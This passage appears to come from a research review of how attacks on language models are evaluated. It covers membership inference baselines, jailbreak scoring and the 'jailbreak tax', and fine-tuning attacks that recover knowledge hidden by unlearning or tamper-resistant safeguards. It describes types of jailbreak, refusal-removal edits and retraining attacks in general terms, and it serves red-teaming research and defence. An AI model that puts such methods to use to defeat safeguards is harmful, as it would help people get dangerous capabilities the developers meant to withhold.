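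The swap also has technical limits. A bag-of-words classifier given new labels for each direction could do well in both, because the teachers' styles differ. This matters less here because the attack gets no labels. The two students also trained at different learning rates, so the second run did not exactly mirror the first.

Evaluators with a single pair of datasets can also run the whole attack on a model that trained on neither. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this control for models that work on tables of data. If the attack still separates the two datasets, it must be using differences between them, and only its additional accuracy on the real target counts as evidence of a leak. Unlike a bag-of-words baseline, this control tests the features that the attack itself relies on.

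### What random splits have left

Das and colleagues recommended testing attacks on models with a random split between training and test data, and suggested models trained on the Pile. But the developers of one version of Pythia removed duplicates only from the training data, which made it differ from the test data. Deleting test documents that overlap with the training data doesn't fully fix this. Wang and colleagues explain that if two near-identical rare documents are both in the training data, only one is kept, but if both are in the test data, both are kept. They report that in earlier work a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of up to 86% on some splits of this kind. Avoiding the problem requires removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which nobody can do once the model has been trained.

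Wang and colleagues found a split that avoids the problem. Developers shuffle the training data and feed it to the model in that order, and some publish copies of the model saved partway through. For such a copy, the data from before that point are members and the data from after it are non-members, and because of the shuffle, the two groups differ only by chance. On Pythia, four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs between 49.0% and 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Six published attacks, tested on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 48.7% and 51.3%, and none was significantly above 50%.

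The standard errors were about 1.3 points, so an attack with a true AUC of 52% could easily have gone unnoticed. The six attacks also needed little compute, and Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to test the method of Hayes and colleagues. The result shows that the usual attacks extract almost nothing from these models, but it does not rule out the weak leak that Hayes and colleagues measured.

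Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, found somewhat more. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training data, including data from the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They selected members to match the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality, rather than relying on a random split. For instance, where the developers had filtered a source by a quality score, they took members from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it. A bag-of-words classifier then scored within 2 points of 50% on every type of text.

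The highest average AUC among the 18 attacks was 68%. One of the attacks that reached it is among the oldest and simplest. It compares the model's prediction error with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The more effective attacks averaged 86% on purpose-built sets of maths problems and 59% on everything else. Repetition in the training data doesn't seem to explain the difference, because web pages that appeared nine times were harder to detect than one of the maths sets, whose problems appeared 1.5 times on average.

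The bag-of-words check is less reassuring here than it was for Wang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues chose the members to match in word frequencies, so a classifier that uses only word frequencies was bound to perform poorly. Differences in word order or layout could remain, and a blind classifier that can detect them would be a harder test, especially for the maths problems.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the measurements without matching the groups. They kept the same non-members but drew the members at random from the training data, and the AUCs moved by up to 42 points in unpredictable directions. On web pages about maths, the AUC of plain prediction error rose by 29 points while that of the compression method fell by 31. A mismatch between the groups can therefore hide a real leak or create the appearance of one, and no standard correction would fix both.

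*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference does work on language models if it combines evidence from multiple documents. If a single paragraph gives an AUC of 53%, averaging the scores of 100 independent paragraphs gives about 77%, assuming the scores are normally distributed. But a blind baseline that gets 53% per paragraph from a mismatch between the groups would also reach 77%. The baseline therefore has to combine as many texts as the attack does, because a dataset that passes the check on single paragraphs may fail it on whole books.

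### Whether new attacks report blind baselines

By late 2026, benchmark builders had largely adopted blind baselines, but attack developers had done so unevenly. *FiMMIA* (2025), which introduces an attack on models that handle text, images and sound, treats a model-free classifier as the minimum any attack should beat. The paper applies such classifiers to several recent benchmarks, finds severe mismatches in most, and uses random splits for its own experiments.

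Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, acknowledge that their Wikipedia datasets may separate old text from new. They use these datasets anyway because hardly any other benchmarks exist for OpenAI's closed models. That is a fair reason to run the test, but it doesn't make the scores easier to interpret. Running a blind baseline on the same texts would have taken almost no extra work.

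Yin and colleagues cite the work on blind baselines, but all six methods they list for comparison use the target model. On BookMIA, their best AUC was 78.4%, clearly better than the other attacks they ran. Das and colleagues' blind classifier had scored 91.4% on that dataset, and 80.3% in its stricter version. On research papers, the new attack reached 92.4%, but the members dated from before May 2023 and the non-members from 2025 or later.

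Two other experiments by Yin and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the dates might matter. In both, they fine-tuned the same model on competition maths problems and then tried to detect those problems. The new method's AUC was 85.9% when the members were from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, and 70.5% when the problems were split at random. The two sets of problems and the training settings also differed, so dates may not account for the whole gap. But the random split is the more trustworthy test, and on it an older attack with a reference model did almost as well as the new method, at 70.3%.

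## 2024–2025: Comparing a jailbroken model with an unrestricted one

Jailbreaks are harder to score than membership-inference attacks, whose guesses can be marked right or wrong by an evaluator who knows the training data. A jailbroken model may answer a forbidden request instead of refusing it, but the answer can still be worthless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Its developers claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed part of a response that looked like a real answer. Souly and colleagues tried the attack and found the full responses generally vacuous or incoherent.

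A jailbroken model can answer badly because the attack degraded its performance or because it never had the ability. Suppose it solves 40% of a set of forbidden tasks. If it would solve 80% without its refusal behaviour, the attack has halved its performance, and a better attack might recover the rest. If it would still solve only 40%, the attack already draws out its full ability. Distinguishing these cases requires an unrestricted reference model, a version of the target without the refusal behaviour.

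The target before the attack can't serve as this reference, because it scores badly by refusing to answer. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter code model refused every request in a test set, so 0% of its outputs were valid code. After the researchers edited the refusal behaviour out of its weights, 95% were valid, though the model had not become better at programming.

### Scoring usefulness as well as willingness

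Souly and colleagues began by improving the judge. Theirs is a language model that marks whether a response is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that they convert to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, as does a willing response that is neither specific nor convincing. A response rated 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.75.

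To test the judge, they paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and took the median rating of each. Few of the 17 attacks in this test worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so they added Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, as a positive control. Without it, the judges would have had few harmful answers to recognise. The table compares four automated judges with the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal.

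| Judge | Average overstatement | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench, a classifier released around the same time | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT with the written rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT as a small fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated the attacks' effectiveness by almost half the scoring scale and tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. StrongREJECT's lead over HarmBench is much smaller than its lead over this method.

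A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. A recipe with one wrong quantity might get full marks from the judge and from human raters who aren't experts. StrongREJECT's developers later released a trial version that also scores accuracy on biology and chemistry questions, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that such scores measure how well responses meet a stated criterion, not how much harm they could do.

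### Jailbreaking a model that already answers

Souly and colleagues suspected that many attacks made the target model less capable as well as less likely to refuse. They tested this by applying 37 attacks to Dolphin, using 313 forbidden requests. Dolphin answers such requests even without an attack, so any difference in score between attacks should come from the quality of its answers. The attacks that best prevented refusals in GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

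They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with the attacks applied. Similarly, the attacks that prevented the most refusals on forbidden requests tended to lower GPT-4o's exam score the most.

Part of this relationship may come from how they measured refusals. They searched for refusal phrases, a method their own test had discredited. An attack that reduces a model to nonsense scores high on non-refusal by that method and low on quality, so some negative correlation is almost guaranteed. But the quality scores don't depend on the phrase search, and the low ones are enough to show that some attacks damage answers.

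Dolphin is also a different model from the three targets, so its scores can't show how much the jailbreaks reduced GPT-4o's performance on forbidden requests. GPT-4o itself answered the exam questions, but they were harmless and had four answers to choose from. Neither test compared the target with a reference version of itself on the questions it refuses.

### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

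In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) first recorded the accuracy of a model that answered mathematics problems without refusing. They then made it refuse mathematics, attacked it, and graded its answers. The model before the refusal step is the unrestricted reference. Because each problem has a known answer, nobody has to judge how convincing a response is.

Their five test sets draw on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, school mathematics problems, and competition mathematics at several levels of difficulty. They induced refusals in one of three ways. The simplest was a system prompt, a standing instruction that the attacker couldn't change. A stronger method was fine-tuning on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 examples of refusals. The third kept the model unchanged and reworded the problems so that its existing safety training made it refuse. The table gives the percentage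 of school mathematics problems that each model then refused.

| Model | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Reworded problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 95.1 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 95.5 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not tested | not tested | 92.8 |

Nikolić and colleagues defined four quantities:

- JailSucc = the probability that the attacked model gives an answer instead of refusing
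- JailUtil = the probability that an answer is correct, given that the model did not refuse
- BaseUtil = the probability that the original model answers correctly
- JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

The jailbreak tax (JTax) is the fraction of the original model's accuracy lost in the answers an attack obtains. Suppose the original model solves 900 of 1,000 problems. After the model is made to refuse such problems, an attack gets 600 answers, of which 360 are correct. Then JailSucc is 0.60, JailUtil is 360/600 = 0.60, BaseUtil is 0.90, and JTax is (0.90 − 0.60)/0.90, or 33%. JTax leaves out the 400 problems the model still refuses. Counting those, the attacker has correct answers to only 36% of the problems.

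The paper defines a successful jailbreak in two ways. In its description of the mathematics tests, a jailbreak succeeds when the answer is numerically correct, but JailUtil would then always be 100%. The intended definition must be the one in the formula, which counts any answer that isn't a refusal.

### What the attacks cost

The eight attacks covered most of the known types. One added a contrary instruction to the system prompt, another fine-tuned the model to answer again, and a third filled the prompt with examples of compliance. Two searched automatically for effective text, one translated the question, and two used another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly.

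The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. When a system prompt had induced the refusals, one of the rewriting attacks reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from the original model's 93.9% to about 8%. The largest loss across all the mathematics tests was 92%. The contrary instruction caused no loss, and fine-tuning and the prompt full of examples caused little.

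Attacks with similar success rates could cause very different losses. Harder problems didn't consistently produce larger losses either. On the hardest competition problems, the worst rewriting attack caused a loss of more than 80%, slightly less than on school mathematics. Losses were no smaller for the largest Llama model than for the smaller ones.

Losses on the biosecurity questions aren't directly comparable with losses on mathematics, because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right, while one that guesses at a free-form number gets almost none right. Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 79.2% on biosecurity, so an attack that reduced it to pure guessing would have a tax of 68%. An attack that reduced it to guessing on mathematics would have a tax near 100%.

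Souly and colleagues ranked attacks in which another model rewrites the request among the most effective, but Nikolić and colleagues found that one of these did the most damage to accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a paraphrased open-ended question can still get a detailed, convincing answer, while a mathematics problem with one altered number gets the wrong answer. A judge that rates how convincing a response is would also miss some of the errors that an answer key catches.

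### Whether the refusal training caused the loss

Teaching a model to refuse might itself damage its ability, an effect known as an alignment tax. In that case, no attack could recover the original accuracy. The attacks that lose little accuracy are good evidence against this explanation. If a contrary instruction restores full accuracy, the model must still have had the ability, so the other attacks must have caused the damage seen under them.

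This argument is weaker for the models that learned to refuse by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attack trains on ordinary questions with correct answers, so it could reteach a lost ability instead of uncovering one the model still had. Nikolić and colleagues also tested the refusing models on other subjects, and a small Llama model fine-tuned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, up from 83.6% before that fine-tuning. This rules out general damage but not damage to its mathematical ability.

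The low losses show only that the added refusal step did little harm. They do not show that real safety training leaves a model's abilities intact. The "unaligned" Llama models in these experiments were off-the-shelf models, so any ability they had lost in their developer's own safety training would also be missing from the reference.

JTax also doesn't show why an attack makes answers worse. It compares the original model on a plain question with the refusing model on an attacked one, so both the model and the prompt change. A rewriting attack may have removed information from the question, although Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave its core alone. Or the attack may have left the question intact but distracted the refusing model. Running the attacked prompts on the original model, as Souly and colleagues did with Dolphin, would help to separate these effects. If the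 original model also failed, refusal training would not be needed to explain the loss.

### Which questions the attacked model answers

JailUtil counts only the questions that the attacked model answers, while BaseUtil counts all of them. The comparison is fair only if the answered questions are about as hard as the rest.

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the original model answers all of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones correctly, so BaseUtil is 90%. If an attack gets answers only to the easy questions, and 90% of these are correct, JTax is zero even though the model has lost a tenth of its accuracy on them. If another attack gets answers only to the hard questions, and 80% of these are correct, JTax is 11% even though the model has lost no accuracy on them.

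Such selection can't explain the largest losses. The original Llama 3.1 70B failed on only 6.1% of the school mathematics problems. Even if an attack got answers to just a fifth of the problems, and these included all the ones the original model had failed, that model would still have solved 69% of that fifth, so a fall to 8% must be mostly real.

The small losses are less certain. With the system prompt on the biosecurity questions, the prompt full of examples got answers less than 20% of the time, and the original model had failed on 20.8% of the questions. The answered questions could therefore all have been ones the original model always got right, or all ones it always got wrong. There is no particular reason to expect either extreme, but a finding that this attack reduces accuracy only slightly shouldn't rest on so few answers. Calculating BaseUtil from the same questions that the attacked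 model answered would fix this, and it requires only the original model's stored answers.

### EvilMath and UnicornMath

Refusing arithmetic is an artificial behaviour. A developer's safety training covers many subjects and uses far more than 10,000 examples, and a model may respond to a dangerous request by holding something back instead of refusing outright. An instruction not to do mathematics is easy to add and probably easy to cancel. A performance loss measured this way shows what an attack can do to a model's reasoning, but not how much performance the model would lose on a request that the developer wanted it to refuse.

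Nikolić and colleagues created EvilMath by having GPT-4o reword school mathematics problems so that they appeared harmful. For example, a problem about selling watermelons became one about selling vials of poison, with the same numbers and answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these problems because of its own safety training.

Rewording alone can make a problem harder, because GPT-4o might drop a number or the target might struggle with an unfamiliar setting. Nikolić and colleagues therefore created UnicornMath by rewording each EvilMath problem again, replacing the harmful items with harmless but equally odd ones such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target solved its UnicornMath version. A problem broken by the first rewording would normally stay broken after the second, so the target would fail it and the problem would be dropped.

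Rewording alone cut Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 95.1% on the original school problems to 52.0% on the UnicornMath problems. Without this control, an evaluator could have blamed a jailbreak for that 45% relative drop.

On EvilMath, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy under the attacks. The rewriting attacks got answers to over 99% of the problems, so unanswered problems hardly affect their accuracy figures. The loss is much smaller than the 91% on Llama, but the model and the problems also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that real safety training makes jailbreaks less damaging.

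The filter introduces a selection problem. A model that solves a problem on 80% of tries can pass the filter and then fail on the next try without any attack. If the baseline uses the same answers that selected the problems, such failures look like a jailbreak tax. Many problems may have been borderline, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on UnicornMath was only 56.5%. Running UnicornMath a second time on the kept problems would give a fair baseline. The harmful words might still disturb the model's reasoning in a way that unicorns don't, and that effect can't be measured separately in a model that refuses the harmful version unless attacked.

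Nikolić and colleagues therefore ask developers to give researchers access to unrestricted versions of their models. With open models, researchers can edit out the refusal behaviour themselves, but the edit could also weaken the model they want to use as a reference. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), such edits changed the MMLU scores of six open models by at most 2.1 percentage points, and by less than one point in five of them. Random edits of the same kind, used as a control, changed the scores by at most 0.6 points. These results suggest that the edits do little damage to general knowledge, but they don't show whether knowledge of the forbidden subjects is affected.

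### Why another benchmark found almost no loss

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) reported in *AgentHarm* that a jailbreak did very little damage to a model's capabilities. They tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search and email, and they simulated the tools. Since they had no unrestricted versions of the commercial models, they wrote a harmless version of each of 110 harmful tasks and used the score on the harmless versions as the reference.

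The attack was a fixed text placed around the request. Under this attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9% respectively, a relative loss of about 6%. If refused tasks count as failures, Claude scored 68.7% under attack, so most of the attacker's loss came from the remaining refusals.

A harmless version of a task gives a less exact comparison than an unrestricted model because it is a different task, which may be easier or harder. Andriushchenko and colleagues also describe their tasks as relatively easy, so damage is less likely to show. But their result fits the low losses that Nikolić and colleagues found for some attacks. Attacks that use a fixed text, a contrary instruction or a list of examples leave the task unchanged, whereas the attacks with the largest losses rewrote the prompt.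 Kaunismaa and colleagues also had no unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They too checked their jailbreak on harmless tasks and found no loss, with average scores of 2.85 with the jailbreak and 2.75 without it.

### Newer models lose less, except perhaps on long tasks

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement at Anthropic with 28 attacks on five newer Claude models. The average relative loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

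They tested each model on multiple-choice science exams with and without the attack. In both conditions, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and took the best score. They measured accuracy over the whole exam. This avoids the selection problem in JailUtil, but it counts a refusal as a loss of ability. The scores below are percentages for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, averaged over the attacks.

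| Exam | Without attack | With attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2.3 |
| VCT (text questions on virology) | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6.3 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step cloning problems) | 97.0 | 73.2 | 24.5 |

One exam, CloningScenarios, accounts for most of the 7.7% loss. The average loss on the other four is 3.5%. CloningScenarios has by far the longest prompts under attack, because its questions are long and many of the attacks encode the whole question.

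Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from a more capable model, possibly because the two studies used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 attacks in the newer study used a cipher, and weaker models often failed to decode the question, while stronger models could decode it and answer normally. The other attacks reduced the performance of every model above Haiku by less than 10% on average. This suggests that much of the jailbreak tax in weaker models comes from failing to understand the question.

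An automated attack on Anthropic's deployed filters reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% at maximum effort. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. This conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for the company that published it. But the models would normally answer the exam questions, so the results don't directly show how well a jailbroken model does on requests it has been trained to refuse.

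Zhu and colleagues avoided that limitation in one preliminary experiment by using Anthropic's own unrestricted version of Opus 4.6. They gave it 30 open-ended biology tasks to carry out as an agent, with and without nine of the attacks. It scored 58.6% without an attack, and the attacks lowered its score by an average of 40% in relative terms, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the exams. This loss is far larger than the one in AgentHarm, but the cipher attacks required the agent to keep using the cipher throughout the task, and it did so only part of the time. An attacker who adapted the method to agents might lose much less performance.

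## 2024–2025: Retraining attacks and the model that never learned

A jailbreak changes only the prompt, so whatever a jailbroken model knows came from its earlier training or from the prompt. A fine-tuning attack trains the model on new data, which can add knowledge. If a model answers 30% of a set of questions correctly before the attack and 60% after it, the attack may have recovered an ability that the developer's safeguards had hidden, or the attack data may have taught the model the answers. It is also possible that further training on any data would have loosened the safeguards.

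The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If the ability was hidden in the model, the developer released it along with the weights. If the model learned it from the attack data, the attacker already had the knowledge in another form. If any further training loosens the safeguards, a company that adapts a model to answer customer emails may remove them by accident.

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
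|---|---|---|
| The attack recovered a hidden ability | The same attack on the original weights, from before the developer added the safeguard | The safeguarded model ends up about as good as the original |
| The attack data taught a new ability | The same attack on a model that never learned the content | This model improves too |
| Any fine-tuning loosens the safeguards | Fine-tuning on an equal amount of harmless data | The score rises about as much as under the attack |

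Comparing with the original weights isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because data that teaches the answers would give both models a high score. Two of the explanations can also be true together. If training on harmless data raises the score on a knowledge test, it has loosened the safeguard and shown that the model already had the knowledge, since the harmless data didn't contain it.

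### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on harmless data. They used versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of general questions and answers, that had no safety-related questions. They cut Alpaca to 14,624 pairs to match Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

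Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils, according to an automated judge. It rose substantially for both models on both datasets. An attack that trains these models on harmful data would therefore need to score higher than the harmless runs before any of its effect could be attributed to the harmful content. If harmful data raised the score from 20% to 85% and harmless data raised it to 70% (invented figures), the harmful content would account for only 15 of the 65 percentage points.

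The scores also varied between runs. In the most extreme case, Llama scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four epochs (passes through the data) on Dolly, depending on the random seed. Repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model also gave different scores, because its responses were partly random. Someone comparing two defences with one run each could easily mistake this variation for a real difference between them.

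Fraser and colleagues then trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions as a self-distillation control. Harmfulness ended up only slightly above its starting point, far below the level reached with human-written answers. After one epoch on the self-written version of Dolly, it was lower than at the start. Most of the damage from training on human-written answers therefore came from something about the text rather than from updating the weights alone.

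The change may not be a loss of safety training. Fraser and colleagues describe the two models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If they trained those versions, Dolly and Alpaca may have taught the models to answer requests in the first place, and part of the rise would be a new ability. However, earlier work that they cite found the effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, which had both already received safety training.

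By contrast, when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own interface, its harmfulness score fell below that of the unmodified model. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning, and a check against usage policies appears in the interface's log. A fine-tuning run on harmless data through a commercial service therefore measures the combined effect of the data and whatever the company does to the model. It can still serve as a control for an attack through the same service if the company treats both datasets the same way, which an outsider can't easily verify.

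"Equal size" also needs a definition. Fraser and colleagues matched the number of pairs, but OpenAI charged them $37.95 to train a model on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, because Dolly's texts are longer. A control should match the attack in the number of tokens and training steps as well as examples.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

A serious attacker would choose data on the forbidden subject, and such data may contain the answers to the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to use relevant data without teaching the model those answers. They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts and divided the facts at random into two groups, T and V. They fine-tuned the model on T and tested it on V.

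The design depends on the facts being independent. For example, learning the year of one historical event barely helps in choosing between 1948 and 1949 for another. So if accuracy on V returns after training on T, the information about V must still have been in the weights.

Three of their datasets contained things the model, Llama 3 8B, had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, with overlapping questions removed. The other contained randomly generated birthdays for invented people, which they first had to teach the model. In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. They measured the result as follows:

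Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same attack)

Giving the original model the same training is sensible because training on T also familiarises a model with the question format. For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, at settings that kept most of the model's other knowledge intact, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

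The ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success because it ignores the 25% that guessing gives. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%. That is 27.8 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or 79%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion here, but it would matter a good deal for a model whose original score was close to chance.

Deeb and Roger also ran a never-learned control, in which they took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, a little above chance, but they took the highest score from a range of training settings, which favours lucky results. They couldn't run this control on the other three datasets because the model already knew those facts, so their argument for those datasets depends on how carefully they chose the questions.

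On the birthdays, two unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored nearly 100%, a model that had never learned the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. An unlearning method tested only on facts added by fine-tuning can therefore look much better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

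A low recovery rate could also mean that the attack was too weak. As a positive control, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to withhold them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy fell to 35%, and the attack raised it back to 83%. The attack can therefore recover information hidden this way, though they warn that it might miss facts hidden separately, each in a different part of the network.

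The approach works for facts, but not for a skill like programming, which can't be divided into independent halves. Training on one half would also teach the model something about the other.

### Models pretrained without the content

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went to the expense of pretraining models that never learned the content. They filtered documents related to dual-use biology out of the training data and, for comparison, trained one model on the full dataset. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

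Filtering training data was proposed as a defence, but models trained on filtered data also serve as a control for retraining attacks. The table gives scores in percent before any attack. Both biology tests use WMDP questions. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all four options together, while in the other it rates each answer separately. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

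| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Weaker filter in the final phase | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |

A model that never learned the content should score at chance before the attack. The strongly filtered model does so on the test that rates each answer separately. On multiple choice, both filtered models score about ten points above chance, perhaps because some relevant text got through the filters or because the options contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the full test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

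They also checked whether the filtered models had just had less practice with exam questions. Training on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's biology score by 2.07 points and a filtered model's by 1.96, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so the filtered models were missing the knowledge itself.

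The main attack fine-tuned each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The attack data included papers that the test questions were based on, so a model could learn some of the answers from it. Without a control model that had never learned the material, nobody could tell how much of a rise in test score came from the papers.

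Suppose the same retraining attack raises a safeguarded model's score from 26% to 42% and a filtered model's from 26% to 31% (invented figures). About 5 of the safeguarded model's 16 points can then be attributed to learning from the attack's training data, and the other 11 suggest recovery of knowledge it already had. This is only an estimate, because the filters also removed some harmless biology. The safeguarded model knows more of the surrounding subject and may therefore learn new facts faster, which would look like recovery.

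The filtered models resisted tampering better than models with safeguards added after pretraining in all but one comparison. The clearest evidence comes from a harmless control run, which used the attack's settings but trained on Wikipedia text. The safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. The Wikipedia text contained little that would help on the biology test, so the training must have uncovered knowledge that the safeguarded models had kept all along and the filtered models lacked.

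This kind of control works better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, pretrained on data without toxic text, were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They suggest that removing documents doesn't remove tendencies such as rudeness or compliance because these don't depend on precise facts.

### Claims of durability that depended on one run

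In 2024, two teams published RepNoise and TAR, defences meant to survive fine-tuning. The TAR paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called TAR the first method to prove robust under the rigorous testing the paper described. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the evaluations with small changes.

The original RepNoise evaluation used the same order of training examples in every run, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones and were correct for one ordering of the data, which happened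 to favour the defence.

The TAR defence was meant to keep a model's score on WMDP's biology questions near the 25% expected from guessing, even after retraining. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks that TAR's developers had tested. The developers had reported that two failed entirely and one raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five random seeds, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the defence was applied. The attacks succeeded more consistently with a more widely used training program and a different learning-rate schedule.

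An early version of TAR rose from about 25% accuracy to above 45% without any attack, when the questions were put in the model's usual chat format and a person or GPT-4o read the full response. A later version passed this test but often produced nonsense on harmless biology questions, and it scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. A score near chance is weak evidence of forgetting if the model has trouble producing sensible text.

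Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on its "retain set", the data its developers used to preserve ordinary abilities. This largely restored the WMDP score too. Whether the run loosened the defence or just repaired a damaged model, most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Text from an unrelated field would be a stricter control, because retain data can overlap with the test's subject.

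The problem with seeds persisted in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which compared RepNoise with a defence called BECON. In single runs, RepNoise did better under two attack settings. The table shows the harmfulness scores after the attack with three seeds. Lower scores are better for the defence.

| Attack setting | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
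| A | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| A | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| B | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| B | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise beats BECON only with the first seed. Under setting B, its mean harmfulness score is still slightly lower than BECON's, but an attacker can run the attack three times and keep the most harmful model. That model scores 46.21 for RepNoise and 34.33 for BECON. As with image classifiers, a claim that a safeguard holds should rest on the worst run. The means and the spread are more useful for measuring how much an attack adds over harmless fine-tuning.

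### What to do when a matched model costs too much

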